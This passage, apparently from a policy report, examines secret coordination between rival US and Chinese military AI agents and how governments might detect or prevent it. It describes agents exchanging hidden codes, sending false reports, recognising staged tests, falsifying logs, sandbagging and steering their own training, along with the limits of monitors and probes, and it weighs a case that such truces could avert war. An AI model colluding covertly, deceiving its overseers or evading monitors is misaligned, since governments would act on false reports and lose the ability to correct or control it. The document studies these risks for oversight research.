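Denamganaï tried this in a simulated market with three sellers and three buyers, all running on a DeepSeek model. The gap was 0.59 when two sellers shared a code, and 0.48 or 0.53 when the seller sending the code also stated its intentions openly. Without a code, the gap stayed between −0.10 and −0.01, whether or not the sellers colluded in some other way. A monitor that read only the sending seller's messages found no collusion in any of the 50 markets. A monitor that read every seller's messages raised a false alarm in nine of the ten markets without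 collusion.

This test suits a government unusually well because it needs only the receiving agent's records and the ability to rerun that agent. Without access to the Chinese system, Washington could check how its own agent responds to Chinese messages, but not how the Chinese agent responds to American ones.

The evidence comes from one model in one market, with a scripted sender and a code that the researcher supplied. The test cannot detect a code that depends on a message's meaning rather than its wording. It would also miss a convention that both systems picked up in training, because the fresh copy would share it and the gap would shrink. This is a serious weakness if American and Chinese models can settle on the same focal points without contact.

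### How much can an outside observer learn?

Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, addresses the situation most like the one at the port: agents that work for different principals, none of whom can look inside the others' models. The proposed detector uses messages, tool use and timing to check, for example, whether one agent's output predicts outcomes that agent should have nothing to do with, and whether the results would look the same if the agents' identities were shuffled. It combines these signals into one score and sets the alarm threshold using episodes known to be free of collusion. Ghanem labels the figures in the result tables as placeholders, so the detector has no measured performance yet.

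The paper's firmer contribution is a limit on every monitor of this kind:

share of collusion caught ≤ α + √(ε/2)

A monitor can catch at most α + √(ε/2) of collusion cases, where α is its false-positive rate and ε (epsilon) measures how far the records of colluding agents differ statistically from those of innocent ones. If ε is 0.005, a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate can catch at most 6% of cases. If it sees only half of the colluders' messages, and each message contributes equally and independently to the difference, the limit falls to about 4.5%.

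A truce can make ε very small, because an agent that finds the Chinese software and leaves it alone may produce almost the same outward record as one that never found it. Even the best analysis of that record would then help little. This limit applies to a monitor that only watches, but a government can also interfere.

### Staged encounters

In a staged encounter, a government places its agent on a test network with a stand-in for the rival and varies what the stand-in does. This applies the forced price cut from the pricing experiments to cyber agents. The stand-in might leave the agent's software alone for weeks and then delete it without warning, or it might be unable to retaliate. The testers planted the rival software themselves, so they know whether the agent's report is false.

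The table gives the behaviour one would expect from each kind of agent.

| Agent | Stand-in holds back | Stand-in suddenly strikes | Stand-in cannot retaliate | Report while holding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetent | Misses the software | Still misses it | Misses the software | Lists nothing |
| Openly cautious | Holds back | Holds back | Holds back | Explains its refusal |
| Deterred or prudent | Holds back | Probably strikes | Strikes | Lists the software |
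| Colluding | Holds back | Strikes | Probably strikes | Lists nothing |

A colluding agent holds back in ways that depend on the rival, much as a deterred agent would, but leaves the rival out of its reports, as an incompetent agent would. The government needs evidence of both behaviors because either one alone has an innocent explanation.

The stand-in could also make an explicit offer. Accepting it would not prove disloyalty, because a loyal agent might play along to learn more, as Elara-3 did in the AI Futures Project's scenario. The government would instead check whether the agent mentions the offer in its next report.

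The U.S. government could build a stand-in for the rival system from an open-weight Chinese model, but it would not know how the Chinese military had retrained its own copy. If the agent's truce depended on something specific to the real Chinese system, a staged encounter with the stand-in would not reveal the truce.

The bigger problem is that the agent may recognise the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, was more careful about secret tools when its prompt mentioned an evaluator. In Mohsin and Rahman's committees, one version of their instruction probe caught 87% of attempts. That fell to 71% when they told every agent that a monitor was examining its messages and activations, and to 55% when they also told the colluders to evade the monitor.

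Running more tests does not help if the agent recognises all of them. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent would collude, and that each staged encounter would expose a colluding agent half the time. After ten clean results, the estimated chance of collusion falls to about 1 in 9,000. But if there is a 30% chance that a colluding agent recognises every test and behaves well, the estimate never falls below about 3%, however many tests the agent passes.

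A government could make tests harder to recognise by planting harmless imitations of the rival's software on networks the agent already guards. It could also require a captured copy of the rival's software instead of an account of the search. Like the results that the trench raids demanded, a captured copy is hard to fake. These measures can be used during ordinary operation, so the agent has less reason to treat them as special.

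### Why most alarms would be false

Even a fairly good monitor can produce mostly false alarms when collusion is rare. Suppose 1 encounter in 1,000 involves collusion, and a monitor catches 40% of those cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. About 99% of its alarms would be false. The 40% figure is between the two results from Kaushik and colleagues' monitor.

In 100,000 encounters, 100 would involve collusion, and the monitor would catch 40 of them. It would also flag 5% of the 99,900 innocent encounters, which is 4,995. Only 40 of its 5,035 alarms would be correct, or about 1 in 126.

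Repeated evidence changes this quickly if the agents keep up their truce from one encounter to the next. An alarm is eight times as likely from a colluding agent as from an innocent one (40% divided by 5%), so each independent alarm multiplies the odds of collusion by eight:

odds after the alarm = odds before × (share of collusion caught / false-positive rate)

| Independent alarms in a row | Chance that the agent is colluding |
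|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 3 | 34% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 5 | 97% |

A colluding agent would set off four alarms in a row only about 3% of the time, so counting alarms over a longer period would work better. Suppose 1 agent in 1,000 is colluding, and the government investigates any agent with at least 10 alarms in 50 encounters. It would catch more than 99% of the colluding agents and flag only about 1 in 6,000 of the innocent ones. Around 86% of the agents it investigated would be colluding.

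Officials who check the alarm count every day and stop as soon as it looks suspicious will accuse more innocent agents than they intended. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* describes a way to avoid this, though it leaves large-scale testing to later work. In the simplest version, a running score starts at 1. Each alarm multiplies it by 8, and each encounter without an alarm multiplies it by about 0.63 (60% divided by 95%). If the government acts only when the score reaches 1,000, an innocent agent has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering action, however long the monitoring lasts. A colluding agent would reach that score after a dozen or so encounters on average.

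All of this assumes that the alarms are independent. If the 5% false-positive rate instead comes from 5% of innocent agents whose odd phrasing always sets off the monitor, the 10-in-50 rule would flag all of those agents, and only about 2% of the agents under investigation would be guilty.

### A second model's opinion

Asking a second model to confirm an alarm runs into the same difficulty. Take two monitors that each catch 40% of collusion and wrongly flag 5% of innocent cases, and suppose the government acts only when both raise an alarm. If p is the chance that one of them raises an alarm and c is the correlation between their verdicts, the chance that both do is:

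p² + c × p(1 − p)

If the two monitors' verdicts are independent (c = 0), the pair catches 16% of collusion and wrongly flags 0.25% of innocent cases, so an alarm from both multiplies the odds of collusion by 64. With a correlation of 0.5, the pair catches 28% but wrongly flags 2.6%, and an alarm from both raises the odds only about elevenfold, barely better than the eightfold rise from one monitor.

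Different models probably have similar weaknesses, since Kim and colleagues found that models often share errors and that more accurate models share more of them. A government that picks the two most accurate models as monitors could therefore get two that miss the same things. A monitor might also share a blind spot with the agent it watches, especially if the same developer built both.

A government would probably learn more from a different kind of evidence than from another model reading the same text. If Mohsin and Rahman's decision probe and a message monitor made independent errors, alarms from both would raise the estimated probability of collusion from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4. A staged encounter or a human inspection of the network could then settle many of the remaining cases.

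Whether an alarm justifies acting also depends on the action. Accusing Beijing on a 1-in-126 chance would be reckless, but swapping in a fresh agent or sending a technician to look at the port might be easy enough to do 126 times.

### Matching the method to the coordination

| Method | Tacit coordination | Open messages | Hidden messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartel screens and regret audits | Can flag odd results but not explain them | Can add evidence from actions | Can add evidence from actions |
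| Joint behaviour compared with a baseline (Nakamura and colleagues) | Possible if the government has a fair baseline | Can reveal harm that the messages do not mention | Possible, with the same need for a baseline |
| Message monitors | No messages to read | Most useful here | Weak without examples of the code |
| Chain-of-thought monitors | Useful if the agent writes down its reasons | Useful for checking motives | Useful if the reasoning mentions the code |
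| Activation probes | Weak on the uninstructed collusion tested so far | Mixed results, mostly with instructed agents | Near-perfect in blackjack with instructed agents |
| Partner and outsider compared (Denamganaï) | No message to reword | Gap stays near zero | Strong for codes in the wording, in one experiment |
| Outside analysis of behaviour (Ghanem) | Little better than chance if restraint looks innocent | No measured results | No measured results, and a proven limit |
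| Staged encounters | Best suited, unless the agent recognises the test | Can test the response to an offer | Only if the stand-in can use the code |

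## What could rival governments do together to detect or prevent it?

Washington could resolve much of its doubt about the agent at the port by checking Beijing's records, and Beijing could likewise check Washington's. Both governments would want to know whether their systems were hiding copies of each other, because both would be worse off if the systems acted together against them. Reid and colleagues note more generally that when agents work across organisations, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can address.

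The two governments have less reason to cooperate when a truce hurts only one of them. If an American agent is deliberately leaving Chinese software in place on the American power grid, Beijing benefits and has no reason to expose the truce. Washington would also be unwise to ask about it, because Beijing would learn from the question that the grid's defences might be failing.

Even against joint action, evidence has to be worth the secrets it gives away. Let p be the chance that the systems are acting jointly, d the amount by which sharing would raise the chance of catching them, L the loss if nobody does, and C the cost of the revealed secrets. Sharing pays if:

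p × d × L > C

If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the systems are secretly coordinating, and sharing evidence raises the chance of detection by 50 percentage points, sharing is worthwhile only if the coordination would be more than 2,000 times as bad as giving up the secrets. Two systems escaping all human control might well be that bad, but a quiet truce at one port almost certainly isn't, so governments would probably keep their evidence of a truce to themselves.

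### What two logs show

Suppose the port has 40 computers. According to Washington's log, the American agent inspected 20 of them in a month and found nothing. According to Beijing's, Chinese software sat undisturbed on 10 of them. Neither log looks odd by itself, but matching them gives this table:

| | Chinese software present | No Chinese software | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **American agent inspected** | 0 | 20 | 20 |
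| **American agent did not inspect** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 10 | 30 | 40 |

Washington knows the totals on the right, and Beijing knows the totals along the bottom. Either government needs both logs to fill in the four cells in the middle.

If the American agent had picked computers at random, about 5 of its 20 would have had Chinese software on them. The chance of picking none is about 1 in 4,600. The agent seems to have avoided the infected computers, since an incompetent agent would have inspected some of them and missed the software. Washington can hardly tell these two cases apart from its own log. If the Chinese agent's inspections also avoid American software, a truce between the agents is a serious possibility.

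There could still be an innocent explanation, such as Chinese operators choosing computers that defenders rarely check. Comparing the dates when each agent removed software would help test this. If each agent starts the day after the other does, and stops when the other stops, a shared habit of ignoring old machines can't explain the timing.

### Comparing logs without handing them over

Beijing's log contains the information Washington sent its agent to find, so Beijing will not share the log while the software is in use. Two cryptographic methods partly solve this problem.

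One option is to seal the logs. Each government would publish a daily fingerprint of its log, a short number computed from the contents and some random data. The random data keeps the fingerprint from revealing the contents, and any later change to the log would produce a different number. The governments could open the logs a year later, when most of the software was obsolete, but they would learn about any joint action a year late.

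The other is a private comparison, which lets two parties count the entries their lists share without showing each other the lists. The governments would learn only the 0 in the top left cell. But Washington could submit a list with one computer on it, and a count of 1 would confirm that Chinese software was there. Forty such comparisons would show where the software was across the whole port. A minimum list length and a limit of one comparison a month would slow this down, but a patient government could still learn something from changes in the counts.

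Neither method ensures that the logs are accurate or complete. A government could leave out its most valuable operations, and an agent could falsify its records before anyone sealed them, as some of OpenAI's agents did with theirs. Random domestic inspections would catch some of this. As a modest first step, both governments could record the same information in the same format. Idowu and colleagues recommend that systems log messages, actions and changes to memory by default. Governments can do this without revealing secrets, and if they don't, they may have nothing to compare later.

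### Joint tests and neutral inspectors

In a joint test, both governments would put their systems on one network and see whether a truce formed. Each agent would face its real counterpart instead of a stand-in. But each government would also see how the other's agent searches, hides and reacts, which would help it defeat that agent. Either government could also submit a version that is weaker or better behaved than the one it uses, and the other would struggle to tell.

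Testing the commercial models that the military versions came from would give away much less. It could show whether American and Chinese models tend to cooperate, but not how military retraining had changed them. Exchanging test designs for each government to run at home would give away even less. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the two countries to swap "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A government could lie about its results, but it would still learn something about its own system.

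A neutral inspector could read both full logs and announce only whether they matched suspiciously. Nuclear inspectors do a loosely similar job when they check that a country has not diverted material from its declared sites. But AI agents, unlike uranium, are easy to copy, so a government could show the inspector one agent while running a hundred others. The inspector would also hold both countries' cyber secrets, which would make it a target for intelligence services. Giving the job to an AI system on a sealed computer would reduce the risk of leaks, but the governments would then have to trust that this third system did not share the first two systems' blind spots or coordinate with them.

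The port's owner could investigate without either government's permission, since it can monitor its own network. It has a clear interest in finding both agents and would presumably remove them.

### Reporting incidents

The option the U.S. and Chinese governments have chosen is an official channel for reporting incidents. Before that, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommended a voluntary channel between civilian agencies that handles technical facts, not blame or intelligence. Governments would have to reveal few secrets, but one could cheat by not reporting an incident.

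A secret truce would almost never qualify for such a report. Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a discrete event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude slow problems and leave clearly adversarial incidents between states to other mechanisms. Three months in which nothing happens at a port meets no part of that definition. Two systems copying themselves onto servers around the world would fit much better, because loss of control is one of the risks the channel is meant to cover.

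Older hotlines between China and the United States have a poor record. Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the 1999 bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade and the 2001 air collision near Hainan. The defence hotline requires 48 hours' notice, which is a long time when AI agents can act every second. It is also unclear what should prompt a call. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found no working criteria for when a government should take an AI incident to other countries.

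In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren also propose regular meetings where officials would agree on definitions, share information and review past incidents. Reviews would suit secret coordination between AI systems better than a hotline, because governments would probably discover a truce between the systems long after it began.

### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

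The first talks on AI between the US and Chinese governments, in Geneva in May 2024, did not go especially well. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls them a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials.

That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement, but it defined no terms and provided for no inspections. An analysis for the John Quincy Adams Society (2025) called the emphasis on human control "a modest but significant entry point" for arms control.

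In September 2026, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the proposal did not include export controls on chips. Days later, during Xi's state visit, both governments announced an AI dialogue and a channel for incidents. The two announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, but the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". China's list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

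The announcements left out most of the details a channel would need to work. A week before the leaders met again, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". But public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents to report or what to do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

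Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The second phrase covers much less than the first, because a cyber agent makes thousands of small military decisions a day, few of which anyone would call a major action. Voice of America reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, November 2026). China's account said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). Neither side has explained how the military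 understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

Even a strict version of these promises would miss most secret coordination. Bessent's second phrase and the 2024 statement are about the decision to attack, but agents in a truce hold back.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

Rival governments have agreed on rules for encounters between their forces before. In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships and aircraft harassed each other at sea, and some ships collided. In May 1972, the two countries signed an agreement that required captains to keep clear of each other, signal their manoeuvres and refrain from mock attacks, such as aiming guns at the other side's ships. Officers from both navies met every year to review the incidents. Dangerous encounters became rarer, but in 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships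 in the Black Sea.

The agreement needed no inspectors, because each crew could see what the other ship did. It also left the navies free to follow and spy on each other. Godek and Elmgren base their proposal on the regular maritime safety talks that the United States and China began in 1998. But China cancelled those talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024.

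Similar rules could work fairly well for patrol drones and would make secret coordination easier to spot. Suppose both governments order their drones to follow rival aircraft but stay at least 500 metres away. If the drones keep drifting 5 kilometres apart, they are not doing so to obey the rule. At the port, a rule against touching the fuel tanks' safety controls would mean the governments had ordered a restraint they both accept, instead of leaving the AI systems to arrange it secretly. But to agree on this rule, each government would have to discuss operations on a foreign network that it would rather deny. They could avoid this by protecting all fuel-tank controls, without naming a port.

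### An official line between the systems

The governments could also let the agents talk, provided that every message was recorded and both governments could read the record. Agents could then warn each other that a computer controlled something dangerous. Both governments could see what the agents agreed, and neither agent would have an innocent reason to communicate anywhere else. The main drawback for secrecy is that an agent reveals its presence by using the channel.

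A fixed menu of messages is safer than free text. Either government could use free text to manipulate the other's agent, and the agents could hide messages in it. With eight possible messages, each choice carries at most three bits of information (2³ = 8), not counting any information in its timing. However, the agents would need only one bit to signal a truce. The governments could reduce this risk by sending messages at set times and checking whether each warning was true.

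An official channel might also teach agents that rivals are worth talking to, and some might keep talking outside it, much as some of OpenAI's models left each other notes when their official tool was off. Before relying on such a channel, the governments could test whether agents with a recorded channel send more or fewer unauthorised messages than agents without one.

### AI systems that obey treaties

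Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi, in *Treaty-Following AI* (2025), propose building agents that carry out their principals' instructions except where this would break a designated treaty. A government that deployed such agents would find it harder to cheat on the treaty, because the agents would refuse to help. The most useful clause for detecting secret coordination would require every agent to tell its own government about any understanding, even a tacit one, with a foreign agent.

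Each government would struggle to prove to the other that its agents obey. Washington would not let Chinese inspectors examine a military model, and developers cannot yet reliably verify what their own models are pursuing. A government could also replace a compliant agent after the inspection. The treaty that the two systems negotiate in *AI 2027* would require even more, because both governments would have to hand power to a jointly built successor.

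Training agents to put anything above their orders is also risky. Treaties are often vague, and if two rival agents both read a clause as a ban on attacking, the result would be a truce that neither government intended. If each agent openly refused to attack and cited the treaty, the governments could at least correct the agents' reading. A treaty-following agent therefore needs to bring doubtful cases to a human instead of settling them with its counterpart.

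### Fines and amnesties for AI systems

Competition law offers more remedies. Idowu and colleagues sort measures against human collusion into five groups and adapt each group to AI agents. They mostly assume a platform or regulator with power over all the agents, but rival states have no such body.

| Measure | Against human collusion | For AI agents | Between rival states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Fines, prison, bans on bidding | Lower scores, fewer tools, removal from the network | Each government can punish only its own agent |
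| Leniency | Amnesty for the first firm to confess | No punishment for the first agent to report | Works best if both governments offer it |
| Monitoring | Audits, screening of prices | Logs, random audits, replays | Each side sees half unless they match logs |
| Market design | Sealed bids, limits on information | Restricted messages, changing partners, varied models | Each side can vary its own agents, but neither controls the network |
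| Governance | Outside observers, staff rotation | Staged deployment, rotated agents, human shutdown | Works at home, while a joint pause needs an agreement |

A fine won't deter a system that owns no money. Idowu and colleagues cite a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which a penalty for charging more than the market average nearly eliminated collusion between pricing algorithms. But those researchers could see every price and change how every algorithm learned. Washington would have to work out which part of its agent's training led to the truce, and punishing the agent might only teach it to hide better. A developer can also copy or slightly alter an agent, so it's unclear whether the next version should inherit the penalty.

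Leniency survives the move to rival states better, because a government can reward its own agent's confession without the other's help. The reward could be exemption from retraining, or more computing time to finish a task. It has to be worth more to the agent than the truce. Let B be the reward for confessing, after which the agents go back to fighting, and r the chance in each round that the other agent confesses first. Confession pays if:

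B ≥ P + (R − P)/(1 − δ(1 − r))

With the payoffs used for the port (R = 3, P = 1) and δ = 0.9, an agent that trusts its partner completely needs a reward of 21 points to confess. If it thinks there is a 20% chance each round that its partner will confess, about 8 points is enough. Washington and Beijing could therefore make each other's offers more effective by announcing the same amnesty, without exchanging any logs. For this to work, each agent would have to know about the other's offer and believe it. A government that was quietly gaining from a truce would have little reason to make a sincere offer.

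Idowu and colleagues warn that agents might file false reports, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards. At the port, Washington could insist on a captured copy of the Chinese software before paying, and pay only once for each truce. An agent that had drifted into a truce during training, with no internal representation of having done so, would be harder to deal with because it would have nothing to confess.

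Fear of retaliation may also keep an agent from acting against the other. Banerjee, as described by Idowu and colleagues, suggests guaranteeing the income of the first pricing algorithm to undercut a cartel, but paying only if the others punish it. In theory, the guarantee alone starts a race to cut prices, so nobody ever has to pay. Washington could similarly promise to restore any software its agent lost to retaliation after striking first. That would remove the threat that sustains the truce, and Washington could do it without telling Beijing anything.

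## Would such coordination be a success or a failure for safety?

A secret truce between AI agents might be preventing a war, in which case breaking it could kill many people. A government that rewards its agent for breaking the truce assumes that the truce is doing harm. Two people who both care about AI safety could therefore disagree about whether the same truce is a success or a serious failure.

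### The case for success

Suppose the United States and China are close to war over Taiwan, and each government relies on an AI system to judge what the other intends. Both governments have mistaken a military exercise for preparations to attack. The systems recognise the mistake, and each makes a first strike look less promising to its government than it is, as long as the other system seems to be doing the same. The crisis passes. If the war would have killed 10 million people and the systems lowered its probability by 5 percentage points, they saved an expected 500,000 lives, and exceeding their instructions looks like a minor offence by comparison.

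Systems that only follow orders might not have avoided this war. Stefan Torges argues in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that two AI systems can each do what their developers want and still end up in a catastrophic conflict. He compares this to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the US and Soviet governments came close to total nuclear war even though both would have considered it a moral catastrophe and would probably have preferred complete surrender.

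Torges doubts that greater intelligence would solve the problem. There are often many deals that both sides prefer to fighting, and each may hold out for the one that suits it best. Game theorists illustrate this with two friends who want to go to a concert together, one to hear Bach and the other Stravinsky. If each buys a ticket for the concert they prefer, both go alone. Rivals may also start from different assumptions, so one may mistake the other's sincere threat for a bluff.

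These failures are more likely when developers train the systems separately, as those in rival states would. Torges points to experiments in which one person offers another a share of some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Average offers were usually 42–48% among Western students, but ranged from 25% to 57% across 15 small-scale societies. Systems with different training could also disagree about what is fair. If two of them still managed to hold back, they would have avoided a real danger. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Dafoe and colleagues called for research into the skills this takes, such as communication and credible commitment.

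Secrecy can also help to make peace. President Kennedy ended the Cuban missile crisis partly by promising to withdraw American missiles from Turkey, on condition that the Soviet Union kept the promise secret. A leader who cannot back down in public might later be grateful to an AI system that had secretly arranged a way out.

However, Kennedy knew about his own secret deal, and neither Torges nor Dafoe and colleagues argue for leaving governments out. Torges thinks leaving the problem to the AI systems would be unsafe, because training may already have fixed their ideas of a fair deal, and bargaining over whose idea to use could also fail. He wants developers to coordinate in advance, by building either compatible systems or a joint one. Developers know less about who would gain from each arrangement, so they have less to fight over. Dafoe and colleagues warn that cooperation can harm the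 people it excludes, as when firms collude. A secret truce between AI systems would exclude both governments.

### The case for failure

A government whose agent is in a secret truce makes decisions based on false reports. Suppose the American agent at the port has reported no hostile software for three months, so the US Navy decides to refuel there during a crisis. If the truce then breaks down, the Chinese agent could shut the port with American ships inside. The truce would have made the conflict worse, and might have helped start it by making Washington overconfident.

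Discovering the truce could be dangerous too. An American official who learned that the agent had been sparing Chinese software would probably suspect Chinese hackers first, and might recommend retaliation. Officials in Beijing, who also hadn't known about the truce, would see the retaliation as an unprovoked attack.

Even a rumour of secret truces could weaken deterrence. For example, a government that would gain 10 points by attacking its rival, but lose 50 if the rival hit back, has reason to hold off as long as the chance of retaliation is above 20%. If it puts that chance at 30%, it is deterred. If it then believes there is a 40% chance that the rival's AI systems would secretly refuse to retaliate, its estimate falls to 18% (0.3 × 0.6), and attacking becomes worthwhile.

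The same rumour might discourage an attack by making the government doubt its own systems, so the overall effect on deterrence is uncertain. But armed forces that stop trusting a system capable of judgment may replace it with a simpler one that retaliates automatically and would be worse at recognising a false alarm.

Another, longer-term danger is that two agents would need the same abilities to avert a war secretly as to act together against both governments. In either case, they would have to find a willing partner, keep a bargain and send home reports that conceal it. In *AI 2027*, the two misaligned systems propose a peace treaty and both countries accept it, so anyone who judged those systems only by whether they had prevented a war would have considered them a success.

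A good motive would be reassuring if governments could check it, but they can't do so reliably. AI models already act covertly for reasons that sound benign. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes Anthropic's Fable 5.2 trying to steer its own training to preserve its values, and mentions that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra secretly underperformed on safety research. These are only "sparks of scheming" in the post's terms, and the models did not seem to have sinister plans. Still, a model that protects its values makes them harder for its developer to correct, even if those values are kind.

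Good values are not enough either. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, attributes most foreseeable failures to harmful values, limited knowledge or a lack of wisdom. An agent at the port could sincerely want peace and still not know that the navy was coming.

### What Petrov did

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, is the best-known example of a person whose judgment may have prevented a nuclear war. On 26 September 1983 he was the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow that received satellite warnings. The computers indicated that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Relations with Washington were very tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people. Petrov told his superiors that the warning was a false alarm, because he thought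 a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, the satellite system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile launches.

Petrov's story is a good argument for letting a person or machine in his position use some judgment, but a much weaker one for secret coordination. He had no pact with an American officer, and his decision did not depend on what anyone on the other side was doing. He told his superiors what he believed, and they questioned him about it and reprimanded him for not filling in his logbook. The port agents, by contrast, send home reports they know to be false.

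If Petrov had been wrong, ground radar would have picked up the missiles within minutes, so historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders would have launched on his report alone. In the port case, Washington has no such backup if it relies on the agent that is hiding the truce.

Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that his colleagues were all professional soldiers, trained to give and obey orders, and he believed that another officer would have raised the alarm. The world may therefore have been lucky that he was on duty. But one officer's bad judgment would have affected only the shifts that officer worked, while a military that used the same AI model in every bunker would get the same judgment, good or bad, on every shift.

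Petrov's case would match the port case only if he had secretly agreed with an American officer that each would dismiss warnings of the other side's missiles. That agreement would have led him to the right decision in September 1983, when the warning was false, but it would also have required him to dismiss a warning of a real attack.

A more recent case involved direct contact between rivals. *Peril* (2021), by Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, reported that General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, had phoned his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and January 2021 to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. Critics accused Milley of going behind the president's back. He told the Senate that other officials had listened in and that he had informed senior members of the administration. His defence therefore relied on people in Washington having known about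 the calls.

### Refusing openly

On a middle view, an AI system may refuse an order openly but may not coordinate in secret. The best argument for this is that if both governments would accept a truce, telling them about it does little harm. If telling them would end the truce, at least one of them did not accept it. Secrecy therefore makes a difference mainly when a government would have rejected the truce.

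That argument has some gaps. A leader might privately welcome a truce but be unable to approve it, as Kennedy could not openly trade away the missiles in Turkey. A government might reject restraint in the heat of a crisis and be glad of it a week later. Telling the government about the coordination may also reveal it to hawks, allies or a spy. The need for speed is a weaker excuse for secrecy, because two drones with half a second to avoid a collision cannot consult anyone first but can report what they did afterwards.

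Open refusal works best when one side's action would start the fighting. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the captain of a Soviet submarine under pressure from American depth charges wanted to prepare a nuclear torpedo. An officer on board said that Vasily Arkhipov, another senior officer, talked the captain out of it. Arkhipov did not need any American to refuse as well, and the captain knew that he objected.

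Conscientious objection works less well if only one of two opponents refuses to fight. Suppose each government's system has an independent 70% chance of refusing. Both refuse 49% of the time, neither does 9% of the time, and exactly one does 42% of the time, leaving its own side exposed. A secret truce avoids the one-sided cases because each system holds back only if the other does. This advantage explains why someone might want more than conscientious objection from these systems.

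Open refusal is also weak because the government can respond by switching to a different model, retraining the old one or giving the job to a person. Arkhipov's captain could not replace him so easily. If a government is determined to start a war, an open refusal may only delay it. But the delay gives officials time to think, and the refusal leaves a record of the objection.

An agent that holds back only as long as its rival does can tell its government so. The American agent could write in its evening report that the Chinese agent seems to be holding back, that it has also held back so far, and that it recommends continuing. Washington could then approve the truce, end it or raise it with Beijing through an official channel. This would keep most of the benefit of a conditional truce without requiring the government to trust an agent whose reasoning it cannot inspect. The truce would end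 if Washington ordered the agent to strike, but Washington has the authority to make that decision.

### How sure is sure enough?

Suppose p is the chance that a case of secret coordination is benign, B is the benefit if it is, and H is the harm if it isn't. Tolerating it is worthwhile on average if:

pB > (1 − p)H

Rearranging gives p > H/(B + H). If the harm would be ten times the benefit, p has to exceed 10/11, or about 91%.

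This compares secret coordination with doing nothing, which is too generous if open refusal was also possible. Let s be the share of the benefit that open refusal would have secured without the risk. The condition becomes:

p > (H + sB)/(H + B)

| Harm compared with benefit | Required p if the alternative is nothing | Required p if open refusal secures half the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 75% |
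| 10 times | 91% | 95% |
| 100 times | 99% | 99.5% |

Mutually acceptable restraint has the best chance of passing. If the port agents spare the fuel tanks' safety controls, and the worst result of their secrecy would be about as bad as a fire, p only needs to exceed 50%. But both governments would have agreed to this restraint, so an honest report would have secured nearly all of the benefit without the secrecy. If the report would have secured 90% of the benefit, p must exceed 95%.

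Restraint that harms the government an agent serves is harder to judge, because the answer depends on whose interests count. The US government would certainly call it a failure if its agent left Chinese software in the American power grid. A neutral observer who counted lives in both countries might disagree if the truce stopped a war from spreading. Many people would also approve if an aggressor's cyber agents secretly took no part in its invasion. But the agents would have to decide who the aggressor is, using information that either side may have falsified. A defender's agents with the same disposition could be persuaded not to defend their own country.

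Joint action against both governments fails however large B is, because p is zero by definition. But it may look like one of the other kinds of coordination from outside. Suppose an official discovers a truce and thinks there is a 90% chance that both governments would accept it, a 9% chance that it comes at one government's expense and a 1% chance that it is part of joint action. If these outcomes are scored, purely for illustration, at +1, −5 and −1,000, the average is 0.9 − 0.45 − 10, or about −9.6. The first two terms add up to +0.45, so the average is negative only because of a possibility that the official considers very unlikely.

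A defender of secret coordination can reasonably reply that B can be enormous too. If the truce is preventing a nuclear war, B might be as large as H, and p would need to exceed only 50%. The case for calling the coordination a success is then strong, and a person who discovered the truce during the crisis might be right to leave it alone until the danger had passed.

Developers and armed forces, though, choose a disposition that an agent will have in every encounter, and most encounters are nowhere near nuclear war. If H is ten times B, 91 harmful truces in 1,000 would cancel out the benefit of the other 909. An agent's own estimate of p should carry little weight with anyone else, because a misaligned agent would give an equally reassuring one.

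### What developers ask of their models

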